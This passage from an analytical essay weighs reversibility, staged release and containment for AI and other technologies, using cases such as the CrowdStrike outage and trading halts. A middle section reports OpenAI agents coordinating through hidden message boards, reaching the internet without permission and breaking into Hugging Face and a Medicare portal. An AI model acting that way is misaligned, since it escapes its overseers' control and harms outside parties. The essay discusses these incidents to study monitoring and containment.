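How much it matters whether a developer can recall every copy of a model depends on the harm the model can do. Suppose 10,000 organisations have downloaded a model that gives bad tax advice, and 99 per cent of them replace it when the developer asks. The harm falls by about 99 per cent, which is nearly as good as a full recall. If the model can instead help a criminal make a weapon, the 100 remaining copies may be as dangerous as 10,000, because the criminal needs only one.

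Publishing a model's weights does make another kind of loss reversible. A clinic that has tested its own copy can go back to it whenever a newer model disappoints, and no company can take it away. But the developer can no longer recall the model. This may be a good exchange if the model can do only moderate harm, but nobody can undo publication if that judgement turns out to be wrong. A developer can keep its options open by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later.

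OpenAI said in September 2026 that binding safety rules should apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*. Such rules would exempt open models, which regulators are least able to withdraw. This exemption is defensible while open models are clearly weaker than the strongest hosted ones, but becomes less so as they catch up.

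### When people do not want to go back

Being technically able to reverse a change and being willing to reverse it are separate conditions. OpenAI learned this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Some users protested so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers, which it could do because it still had the model. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

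OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). With as many users as ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would still be up to half a million people. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Some users tried to build their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

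*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the "#Keep4o" protests and found signs of an emotional relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27 per cent). Only 93 posts combined such attachment with dependence on the model for work. Many users, especially paying ones, objected to losing the right to choose their tools. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the first removal, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

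*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Almost 10 per cent concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Others raised practical questions, such as how much notice OpenAI had given, how fast it had removed the old model and whether the replacement was ready. A provider can answer these questions about how to carry out a reversal without keeping every model for ever.

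It is harder to decide whether such protests show that a withdrawal is a mistake. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of OpenAI's models, tested the complaint that the newer ones were cold and found that their empathy had not changed. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If so, the most harmful products might be among the hardest to withdraw.

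That warning is reasonable, but it is not a reason to dismiss the complaints. Nearly three quarters of the posts in the smaller study contained no sign of emotional attachment, and a novelist who loses a tool in the middle of a book has an ordinary grievance. Posts by protesters are also weak evidence about the many users who switched without comment. The difference between the two GPT-4o cases fits the usual account of entrenchment, since people had used the flattering update for a few days when OpenAI withdrew it but had used GPT-4o for over a year when OpenAI first retired it. A provider that may need to withdraw a model can tell users so at the start, give a date, and let them take their records with them.

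### Paying for a way back

Gans's model showed that people can adopt a technology faster if they can later abandon it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) therefore recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible, perhaps by reforming institutions and infrastructure, as insurance against unforeseen harms.

AI can produce convincing forgeries of historical documents and photographs. In his research paper, Gans suggests creating a digital library now and giving each record a time stamp that nobody can alter. People would then have reason to doubt any supposedly old document that later appeared without a stamp. The library would be a fallback for the historical record, but people can build it only while they can still tell which records are genuine.

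Gans treats reducing the damage as a form of insurance, like reversibility, and each can partly replace the other. In the example of the city and its road chemical, being able to go back was worth almost £0.5 million when the city could learn only by treating its roads. If engineers could halve the damage by coating the bridges, the city's expected gain would be £1.32 million if it could go back and £1.14 million if it could not, so being able to go back would be worth only £0.18 million. A government should therefore compare the price of reversibility with the price of reducing the harm, and may need less of one if it buys the other.

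Competition is a serious obstacle to following this advice. In the fallback calculation, an organisation that drops its fallback saves 2 per cent of its budget every year. For a firm whose profit is 3 per cent of its budget, this raises profit by two thirds. The chance that it will not need the fallback in the next five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the decision will more often than not seem right. The firm can also cut its prices, and rivals that kept their fallbacks may lose customers or drop theirs too. If several firms without fallbacks use the same AI supplier, they may all fail in the same week, leaving their customers with no alternative.

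A rule that requires every firm to keep a fallback, much as all banks must hold capital against losses, removes this advantage. Inspectors would have to test the fallbacks, since a firm could otherwise comply with a written plan that hardly ever works. Such a rule also applies only to firms under one government. The leading AI companies have begun to ask for common limits, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict ones on the same day. But limits on how companies develop AI would not by themselves make the companies' customers keep a fallback.

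The other objection is that people who can easily undo a change will take less care. Suppose a company makes one bad update a year, which costs it £1 million without a rollback and £100,000 with one. Each bad update also does £300,000 of harm to users before anybody notices, with or without a rollback. At one bad update a year, a rollback would reduce the total loss from £1.3 million to £400,000. But if staff test less because they can go back, and bad updates rise to five a year, the company still saves money, losing £500,000 instead of £1 million, while its users lose £1.5 million instead of £300,000, and the total loss rises to £2 million.

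OpenAI says it launched the flattering update because users had reacted well to it, so the case is not evidence that an easy rollback made anyone careless. The risk of such carelessness is greatest where the harm that remains after a rollback falls on people outside the company. Some software companies limit this risk with an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure allowed for a service each quarter. A team that uses up its budget has to stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again. An error budget could include harm to users as well as time out of service, and a regulator could set it if the company would not.

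## Containing errors while a change goes on

A company with a good rollback process and a strict error budget still harms some people before it responds to a mistake. When nobody can slow a change or undo it quickly, people can limit how many others a mistake reaches. This containment can partly replace going slowly, because it keeps the damage small while people notice the problem and respond.

### How many people a mistake reaches

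The expected harm from a faulty product is

people exposed × rate of harm × time to stop

Suppose 10 million people use a new app that harms one user in 10,000 each day, and the company takes five days to notice and withdraw it. The app harms 1,000 people a day and 5,000 in total. If the company had released it to 1 per cent of users first, the app would have harmed ten people a day and 50 in total. An attentive company could still notice ten cases a day.

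A small release reduces harm by a smaller proportion if the company waits for a certain amount of evidence before acting. Suppose only one victim in ten complains, staff start withdrawing the app after 20 complaints, and the withdrawal takes four days. The app harms about 200 people before the twentieth complaint, however many people use it. During the withdrawal it harms another 4,000 people in the full release but only 40 in the small one, so the totals are 4,200 and 240. The small release also takes 20 days to reach 20 complaints, while the full release takes about five hours.

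A company can reduce both the wait and the 200 by looking for harm instead of waiting to hear about it. If its staff contacted every user in the first stage, they would find 20 cases in two days. This is practical with 100,000 users but hardly possible with 10 million.

Some failures cause others. If each causes 0.8 more on average, the total is five times the initial number, so 5,000 initial failures lead to 25,000 in all. Halving the number of users would halve the total to 12,500. Halving the spread instead, so that each failure causes 0.4 more, would cut the total to about 8,300.

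Starting small helps much less when each failure causes more than one further failure, because the total then has no limit. Suppose each failure causes two more the next day. One failure grows to a total of 63 within five days and more than 2,000 within ten. Making the release a hundred times smaller delays reaching any given total by less than seven days. The company has to cut the links through which failures spread, or stop the product, within those few days.

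### CrowdStrike and staged release

In a staged release, a company releases a change to a small group first and widens the release only if no harm appears. Software engineers call the first group a "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of Falcon went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller updates, which told Falcon what new kinds of attack to look for, were not released in stages.

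At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these smaller updates with an error in it, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. The consequences were large because many organisations that run critical services used Falcon. Airlines grounded flights and businesses closed. Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, about $5.4 billion, according to The Star's *CrowdStrike’s CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online* (2024).

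The repair took far longer than the withdrawal. Some computers kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. Technicians had to apply a workaround to each of these machines by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. More than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by 29 July. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, cancelled thousands of flights and returned to normal only on 25 July, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*.

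A computer crashed as soon as it loaded the faulty file, so the damage depended on how many computers received the file in those 78 minutes. On average, about 109,000 received it each minute. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1 per cent first and noticed the crashes before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

A small first stage also speeds up repairs. Suppose an airline has 40,000 crashed computers and technicians who can repair 6,000 a day. The repairs take almost seven days and the average computer is out for more than three, so the airline loses about 133,000 computer-days. With only 400 crashed computers, the same technicians finish in less than a tenth of a day, and the airline loses about 13 computer-days. Cutting the number of failures by a factor of 100 cuts the lost time by a factor of 10,000, because each computer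 also waits less time for repair.

CrowdStrike skipped the stages because attackers change their methods quickly, and the small updates were meant to let it respond at "operational speed". Trying every update on 1 per cent of machines for an hour would have left the other 99 per cent without the new protection for that hour. That is a good reason to skip the stages when an attack is already under way, but the faulty update was only meant to gather information about possible new techniques. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

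The company also trusted its record because four earlier updates of the same type, sent out in March and April, had worked as expected. But by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, four clean releases cannot rule out a failure rate as high as one in two. A checking program that should have caught the bad file passed it because the program itself had a bug.

The crash is strong evidence for staged release when faults are immediate and obvious. The evidence is weaker for faults that users enjoy or do not notice. OpenAI had tried its flattering update on a small group, and the group's approval was one reason for the full release.

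### Building in compartments

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the advantage of separate compartments in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make equally good watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

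Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Tempus completes a watch on about one attempt in 23,000. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of steps needed to add n pieces in a row is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

By this calculation, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten pieces each, which takes about 1,170 steps, so he finishes about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher calculation gave a factor of about 4,000.

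Hora also has to join the units together, so without interruptions he needs 1,110 steps for a watch and Tempus only 1,000. By the same formula, Tempus is faster if the chance of an interruption at each step is below about one in 5,000, or one interruption for every five watches. An organisation that seldom sees a failure may therefore regard its compartments as waste and remove them, which would be a mistake if its rare failures are large.

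Some of the limits on the CrowdStrike failure were accidental. Macs and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes when the faulty update was being distributed. A hospital that ran half its wards on another system would have kept those wards going, but every year it would have had to buy and maintain two systems and train staff on both.

Organisations that share a supplier, like the waterworks that buy the same chemical, are in the same compartment, because an error by the supplier can affect them all. A manager may not discover the connection beforehand, because it may be two or three contracts away, as when two software firms rent computers from the same company. The manager can ask suppliers whom they depend on, but competition discourages firms from paying for a separate supplier or keeping a fallback.

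### Trading halts and regulatory sandboxes

Stock exchanges limit some failures by stopping trading automatically. The United States introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Trading now usually stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 per cent and ends for the day at 20 per cent. Officials set these limits in advance, so nobody has to spend time deciding while prices are falling.

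The best evidence for short halts comes from 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The exchange paused trading for five seconds in a major futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell at a later date), and the contract's price then began to recover. The pause probably helped, because much of the selling came from computers reacting to one another. Halts did less in March 2020, when investors feared a pandemic, because time to think does not remove a good reason to sell. They stopped trading on four days, and on three of these the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

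A badly designed trading halt can spread the harm it should contain. In January 2016 China began pausing stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two limits were so close together that the first served as a warning to sell, and investors who feared being unable to sell later hurried to do so before the market closed. The limits ended trading early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Prices might have fallen anyway, and there was no similar Chinese market without halts for comparison.

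A regulatory sandbox contains a new product by letting a firm sell it to only a small number of customers for a fixed period, under the regulator's supervision and often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early and influential one for financial firms in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the British sandbox. This is evidence that sandboxes help new firms, but the capital raised measures investors' confidence, not harm to customers. Firms that apply may also be more careful than others, and customers may be more cautious with a product they know is on trial. A sandbox works best for harms between a firm and its customers, such as a payment that goes astray, because the regulator can require the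 firm to compensate them. It gives little warning of what happens when every firm sells the product.

### AI agents outside their tests

Software engineers also use "sandbox" for a computing environment isolated from other systems. In 2026 OpenAI's agents acted outside such environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a message for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission, and in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw both kinds of behaviour. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and staff opened a security incident the next day. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. But the leaders of the response did not know that the agents had been communicating or what that meant. By 8 July the agents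 had set up a new message board, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had responded to an attack by an autonomous AI agent system. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it with the attack. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on 21 July. Hugging Face learned whose agents were responsible ten days after the attack began, and OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first message.

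Hugging Face could close its systems without knowing who had entered them, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained control of a group of its research computers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the events of 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had meant all of them to work alone. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were taking part.

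In terms of the spread calculation, each agent that found the board brought in more than one other, at least at first. Part of the later growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. Activity fell sharply from 12 July, mainly because many agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that they could use. A time limit on each run contained some of the harm, but only after the break-in.

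These findings deserve considerable weight because Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, took no payment, and read transcripts that the company had not edited. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not investigate OpenAI's own account of the earlier months.

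OpenAI had monitoring that could have shortened the lag but had not applied it to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so a different kind of incident would be a fairer test. OpenAI also concluded that the models' aims were as much to blame as the security around them, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

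OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like a trading halt. When the most severe alerts arrive, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, by contrast, tests resumed while the people in charge still did not know important facts.

Another case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public material, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents a minister released to parliament. The table uses Australian dates.

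| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters and OpenAI eventually records the incident | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI investigates and emails the government agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency reads the email, confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it had gone back over billions of runs. It sent its email to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff read it almost 36 hours later. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard on 19 September. OpenAI told Australian officials that it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", while Albanese said that it had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

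Over these 88 days, the harm seems not to have grown, and officials rated it "low". But the flaw in the portal remained open to anyone else who found it. The agency could have acted faster after OpenAI's email, but that period was less than a tenth of the total.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of such risks. They include considering deadlines for reporting incidents but do not yet impose any, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). A deadline that ran from the day of discovery would have shortened only the middle stage of the Medicare case. It could also make companies less eager to search their old records, unless the law required them to.

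METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. The Decoder reports that it has documented dozens more across the major companies. Logs would give a better idea of how often containment fails. The known cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, because companies find only the failures they look for and nobody has published the number of runs that stayed within bounds.

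### Information that people cannot confine

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The platform can delete such a dataset, but it can't prove that nobody downloaded it first. A leak is different from a computer crash, after which technicians can count the affected computers and repair them one by one.

Limiting the number of people who know a secret helps less than it may appear. If 100 people know it and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With ten people it is about 90 per cent. Once one of them publishes the secret, having kept the group small no longer limits its spread.

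Sometimes people can make leaked information useless. A company whose passwords have leaked can change them within minutes, and OpenAI cancelled the agents' stolen access in this way when it rebuilt its service in July. Nobody can do the same for a patient's medical history or instructions for making a weapon. For these, containment has to prevent even the first leak, so a staged release that allows a few leaks to learn from them is the wrong method.

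### Failures that look harmless at first

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Most of the early signs had innocent explanations. A message from one agent to another could be a curiosity, and overloaded services are common in large companies. It is easy in hindsight to tell the signs that mattered from the many that did not.

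Faster and more numerous actions make this problem worse. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, consider N actions, each with a small chance p of causing an irreversible loss. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, a system that takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one unsafe action each day. At a million actions a day, the chance is about 63 per cent. A supervisor who checks any single action will almost always find it safe. Shu and Wei conclude that AI systems should have no authority to make decisions that are very hard to reverse, however reliable each decision seems.

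Their result depends on the risk per action staying above some minimum as the number of actions grows. If engineers halve that risk each time the number of actions doubles, the total risk stays about the same. The OpenAI agents also did not act independently. When failures come together in this way, losses are less frequent for the same average risk, but each is larger. The formula gives the chance of a loss but not its size, and compartments reduce the size.

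A company can respond to an ambiguous alert by pausing the change first and investigating afterwards. Suppose a pause costs £10,000 in lost work and an unchecked incident costs £20 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds one in 2,000, so a sensible company should expect almost all its pauses to be false alarms. Staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms will be tempted to ignore the next alert, and managers will be tempted to raise the threshold for pausing.

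Compartments reduce this strain. If they limit the same incident to £200,000, a pause is worthwhile only when the chance of the incident exceeds one in 20. The company can let far more doubtful alerts pass without stopping work, provided that the compartments are separate.

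## What could be undone or contained in an AI transition

An AI transition would bring many changes at once, and rollbacks, fallbacks and compartments would work much better for some than for others. The table rates six of these changes on how fast they move compared with the correction lag, how well their errors stay local and how easily people could go back. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these properties for most of the changes.

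| Change | Speed against correction lag | Containment | Reversibility | Fails first | Could design repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer use of hosted models | Days for obvious faults, years for slow harms | Weak, as one update reaches everyone | High for the model, lower for habits | Containment | Mostly |
| Automated office work | Harm may take years to show | Fair, unless firms share a supplier | Falls as skills disappear | Reversibility | Partly |
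| AI in government decisions | Quick decisions, slow appeals | Weak within one agency | High while officials can still decide cases | Containment | Mostly |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Spreads in months, defences take years | None after a leak | None | Containment | Only by blunting its use |
| Concentrated economic or military power | Can outrun elections and treaties | Weak | Lost once opponents cannot remove the powerful | Reversibility | Only beforehand |
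| AI systems doing AI research | May keep accelerating | Good inside the developer's computers | High until others copy the results | Speed | Partly, by slowing down |

### Chatbots, offices and public agencies

A chatbot provider can largely contain a fault that shows quickly by releasing changes in stages and keeping an earlier version to restore. Slow harms are harder to contain, such as people gradually coming to depend on a chatbot for company. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the difficulty by comparing transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so neither companies nor regulators have had a clear error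 to correct.

Providers could make slow harms easier to trace by withholding each new feature from a random 1 per cent of users for two years. With 500 million users, that would give a comparison group of 5 million, large enough to reveal small differences if somebody surveyed both groups. The comparison would not reveal harms that reach everyone, such as a decline in public debate, because people without the feature live in the same society as people with it.

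In office work, people are much harder to replace than equipment. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each work for 40 years, so that 25 join and 25 retire every year. AI takes over the beginners' tasks, and employers stop recruiting for ten years. The 750 remaining members are all experienced and the work gets done, so nobody sees a problem. If employers then resume recruiting 25 people a year, the number stays at 750 for thirty years and returns to 1,000 only after forty. If they recruit 50 a year, the number recovers in ten years, but the last recruits may need another ten to become experts.

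Software design can help people keep their skills. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than other students in later exams without it. Students whose version gave hints but no answers did not fall behind. This finding is more useful than the comparison of forgetting rates that Park and colleagues build on it. They describe a 25-fold range between fields, but they measure forgetting per session for students, per week for doctors and per month for pilots. When both rates are converted to monthly, doctors appear to forget about 43 times as fast as pilots. That gap may reflect how the studies measured skill, since Park and colleagues treated a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots on a test as a 38 per cent loss of ability.

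When a public agency automates decisions, the system repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas officials' mistakes vary. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Australia's "robodebt" scheme did more damage with much simpler automation. From 2016 it compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with averages from tax records and sent out debt notices, many of them wrong. The government abandoned the method in late 2019 after a court challenge and agreed in 2020 to repay A$721 million. The government could return the money, but a royal commission later heard from mothers who linked their sons' suicides to the debts.

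An agency can find such errors sooner if officials decide a random sample of cases without the system. Suppose the agency decides 2,000 cases a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Officials who recheck 50 cases a day have a 64 per cent chance of finding a wrong decision on the first day and will find about five a week, enough to notice a pattern. If the agency instead waits nine months for an appeal to reach a court, it makes more than 7,000 wrong decisions in the meantime. Sampling works only if officials can still judge a case unaided and somebody has the authority to stop the system.

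Shu and Wei would deny AI systems authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, over critical resources such as weapons and energy controls, and over the expansion of their own powers. They present a theorem that these limits keep people in charge, but its proof shows at most that an AI system's influence has some upper limit, and it assumes that people's influence is greater. The three limits are still a sensible checklist for a ministry.

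Agencies can also be too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments are slow to offer their own service. Private companies then do part of the state's work with less accountability, and officials learn little about the chatbots' mistakes.

### The time before a danger spreads

Once dangerous technical knowledge has leaked, people can only limit what others do with it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, starts from this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments may be able to enforce limits on the most advanced AI systems, because these need enormous computing clusters. Limits on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus, get harder to enforce every year because the cost of reaching that level falls. She imagines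 a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that first costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after a little over four years.

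Toner instead proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to work on society's capacity to adapt as well as on the models.

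People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. If water companies need 18 months to replace their vulnerable systems and the buffer is six months, they will have replaced a third of them by the time the capability spreads. A three-month delay in publishing open models raises this to half. If tests show a year before the buffer begins that the capability is coming, the companies can finish in time. Replacing half the systems may give much less than half the protection, though, because attackers can target the ones that are still vulnerable.

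The buffer may be shorter than the time it takes for training costs to fall. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A criminal group that would have to wait four years before it could afford to train a model can use one as soon as a richer developer publishes it. The buffer therefore depends on how soon the most open of the leading developers publishes its models.

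Toner does not claim her strategy will succeed. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long dealt with criminals who have better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than they are.

### Resilience and its limits

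Narayanan and Kapoor reject most restrictions on who may have powerful AI and prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three would help whatever AI turns out to be: strengthening institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and setting up early warnings and defences. The fourth, which includes open models and competition between developers, would help if AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, but could make a far more capable AI harder to control.

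Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changes its mind cannot take back models already published. They could reply that the government loses only a few months, because others would soon match the models anyway. They also argue that restrictions make society fragile. If everyone relies on a few approved models, one weakness affects everyone, as happened with worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The CrowdStrike failure supports that argument. Whether open release is worth the loss depends on what people would have done with those months of Toner's buffer.

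The disagreement is also about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in important work, because a system has to prove itself in minor tasks first. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would not be trusted with more important tasks. They accept that regulation would be harder if adoption were so fast that regulators intervened too late, but said in 2025 that they had seen no such case in consequential work.

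By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished more firmly between AI in jobs and AI in attacks, since an attacker can do harm without any organisation adopting the technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had given them a responsible job. Slow adoption therefore protects more against workplace mistakes than against attacks or escapes. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes a related objection. AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that does not mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

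### Power that removes the means of correction

Rulers have always needed many other people, and those people can resist: soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can deliberately lose files, and supporters can change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated armies and bureaucracies could let a leader rule with far fewer supporters. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it. Because their loyalty would not fade, citizens would lose one of the ways earlier tyrannies ended.

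Speed makes such a seizure of power harder to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do researchers' work to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and they illustrate this by imagining the last century running ten times as fast. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a far riskier course. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if technology kept its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

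One response is to solve alignment, the problem of making advanced AI follow its designers' intentions, and then let the AI solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some tasks, such as drug discovery, where AI may soon overtake chemists who search by hand today. But a group could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and the more capable systems that came later would then belong to that group. Other opportunities close early because treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and first rules tend to last. For example, the main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly sixty years.

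Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Imagine two countries with equal chances of gaining complete dominance through AI. They could agree that the winner will keep 80 per cent of the power and leave the loser 20. If each values power by its square root, so that the first share matters more than the last, the agreement is worth

½ × √0.8 + ½ × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

to each of them, compared with 0.5 for a contest in which the winner takes everything. After the contest, the winner would be giving up 1 in return for 0.89 and would refuse to sign. The same calculation exposes the weakness of the plan, because the winner has the same reason to break the agreement and nobody left to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems might one day enforce such treaties. A treaty that enforced itself would also be one that both sides could regret and be unable to leave.

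They also recommend spreading data centres and the supply of advanced chips across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many people. Wide access helps keep power from concentrating, but it conflicts with containing dangerous knowledge because it gives more people the means of attack. Hosted models reduce this conflict, because many people can use them while the provider can still withdraw them. But the provider then holds much of the power, and people need a court or regulator strong enough to overrule it.

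### A slow loss that nobody chooses

People can also lose influence without a coup. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition has mostly served people partly because firms and governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI does more of these jobs, governments, economies and cultures need human participation less. People may hand over one task after another because AI does each one better, and these sensible decisions may together leave them with little influence over what happens.

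This change could be slow at every stage and still be impossible to reverse. Each step looks like an improvement on the one before, so people who compare each year only with the last see no error to correct. By the time they object, they may have lost the influence over governments that they once had through strikes, taxes and votes. A slower pace gives them more time to respond, but it also lets everyone adapt further to the new arrangement.

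The argument depends on how far institutions serve people only because the institutions need them. Oil states are a rough test, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are dictatorships, but Norway, which found its oil after decades of democracy, has remained democratic. One country is weak evidence, but the order of events suggests a precaution. A country could decide how to tax income from AI, and who will control that money, while most voters still earn wages that the state needs to tax. It could also record a baseline, such as the share of public decisions that officials could make without an AI supplier, and compare each later year with that baseline instead of with the year before.

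### A request for an extra year or two

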